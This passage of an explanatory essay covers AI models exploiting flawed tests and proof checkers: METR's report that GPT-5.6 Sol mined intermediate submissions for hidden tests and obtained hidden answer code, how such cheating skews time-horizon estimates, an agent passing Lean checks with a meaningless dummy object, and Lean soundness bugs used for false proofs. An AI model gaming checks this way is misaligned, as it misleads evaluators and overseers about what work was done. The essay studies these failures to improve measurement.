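A small search budget gives real protection when mutation is blind. If the model often sees the flaw, even a single candidate is risky, and nearly all the remaining increase in risk comes within the first ten candidates. In the last row, the budget makes no difference because the model either recognises the flaw in a task or doesn't. A researcher might misread such a flat curve as evidence that search is harmless, even though the exploits already appear at the smallest budget.

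However, an exploit at N = 1 doesn't prove that the model recognized the flaw. Feldt's brake controllers broke his simulator almost immediately because extreme braking is easy to produce by accident. The evidence is stronger when the model mentions the flaw in its reasoning or code before the exploit appears, as in the logic puzzle.

A single attempt (N = 1) can also involve a large search. An agent on a long task may run hundreds of commands, test partial solutions and learn from each response. The number of tokens or actions may therefore measure such an agent's search budget better than the number of attempts.

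Training also complicates the comparison, because rewarding a model for programs that pass flawed tests can teach it to look for flaws. Its first candidate then reflects a search done during training, months earlier. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-5-mini in both training and ability, so either could explain a higher exploit rate. To isolate the effect of search budget, researchers would have to run one fixed model many times, hide the scoring code in half the runs, and record the attempt or token at which each exploit first appears. The kernel study comes closest because it separates new exploits from copies, but its counts are totals over all 40 attempts.

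Like the anecdotes from digital evolution, the published cases are a selected sample. Sakana AI disclosed its exploit after outsiders questioned the results. Georgiev and colleagues describe cases of cheating but do not report how many runs had none.

### What cheating does to a measurement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). With METR's own agent software, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested so far.

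METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model seems more likely to have recognized these exploits than to have found them by luck, since each required it to treat the test itself as a source of information.

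| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its outputs are the same. This can happen when the cheating is mainly on long tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves every task of up to eight hours and cheats on all longer ones. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is just above eight hours, where the model's success rate drops below half. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops, and the horizon is beyond the longest task in the set. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the results on long tasks that are needed to locate the horizon, which is why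 METR's middle estimate has such a wide interval.

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

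None of the three estimates relates cheating to the search budget. METR adds that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate. OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

### Formal proof checkers

Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in the programming language Lean. A relatively small part of Lean, the kernel, checks the proof against fixed logical rules. Unlike a learned verifier, a correct kernel never accepts a wrong proof of the statement it is given. Making more attempts therefore doesn't increase the risk of accepting a wrong proof, and the accuracy of best-of-N equals its coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N attempts is correct.

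The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone might try to write Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but leave out "greater than 2". A program can disprove that version immediately, since 2 is not the sum of two primes, but this leaves Goldbach's conjecture unresolved.

Errors like this are common enough to matter. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection led by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not mean what their writers intended. They regularly run AlphaProof, an automatic prover, on the collection, and mostly find faulty statements when they inspect its proofs and disproofs. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a standard benchmark, reports 16 problems that were unprovable as written and others that were much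 easier than the originals.

A prover finds the faulty problems first because genuine open problems are hard. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open problems contain an error that makes them easy. If a prover solves 24 of these and 10 of the genuine ones, 71 percent of its successes are artefacts. If a larger budget lets it solve all 30 faulty problems and 60 genuine ones, the share falls to a third. More search therefore makes a success more trustworthy in this case, the opposite of its effect in the resampling example.

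The risk grows when the language model also writes the statements or definitions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a run in which a system of agents tried to formalise a recent result that depends on number theory missing from Lean's library. The system rejected proofs that assumed unproved results, so an agent represented a central mathematical object by a dummy with placeholder values. The code passed every automatic check, but the developers write that it "proves nothing real". Later steps needed properties that the dummy didn't have, so the run stalled before reaching its target.

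*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised results from statistical learning theory, reports three faulty target statements that an AI system had reviewed repeatedly without catching the faults. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The kernel had correctly rejected the attempted proofs, but its rejections didn't show that the statements were at fault. The project recommends that people review every target before the search begins. Fixing the target in advance also prevents a prover from changing the statement to one it can prove. *Formal Conjectures* describes proofs that used statements already in its collection to confirm newly announced results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

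The checker can also contain bugs, and several became known in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could make Lean accept any theorem, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

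A more serious bug followed within days. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The supposed proof exploited a gap in the kernel's handling of certain data types. The developers published a fix one hour after receiving a report, according to their account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) includes a warning that this bug could get past comparator too.

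A bug of this kind is worse than a faulty statement because it can be exploited for every theorem. Once a language model can use it, the chance of an exploit at N = 1 can be high on any problem. Running a second, independently written checker helps catch wrong proofs that pass the first by accident. If a random wrong proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing each checker, and the checkers failed independently, its chance of passing both would be one in a million. The second checker offers less protection against someone who knows both programs. The independent checker nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

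In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a false proof that Lean displayed as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, in a basic function for cutting up strings of text, and the security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The reported discoveries in Lean came from people examining the checker with AI help, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary proof search would run into such a bug. Kumar's proof was a deliberate demonstration, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that anyone who reviewed it, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Its author has bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.
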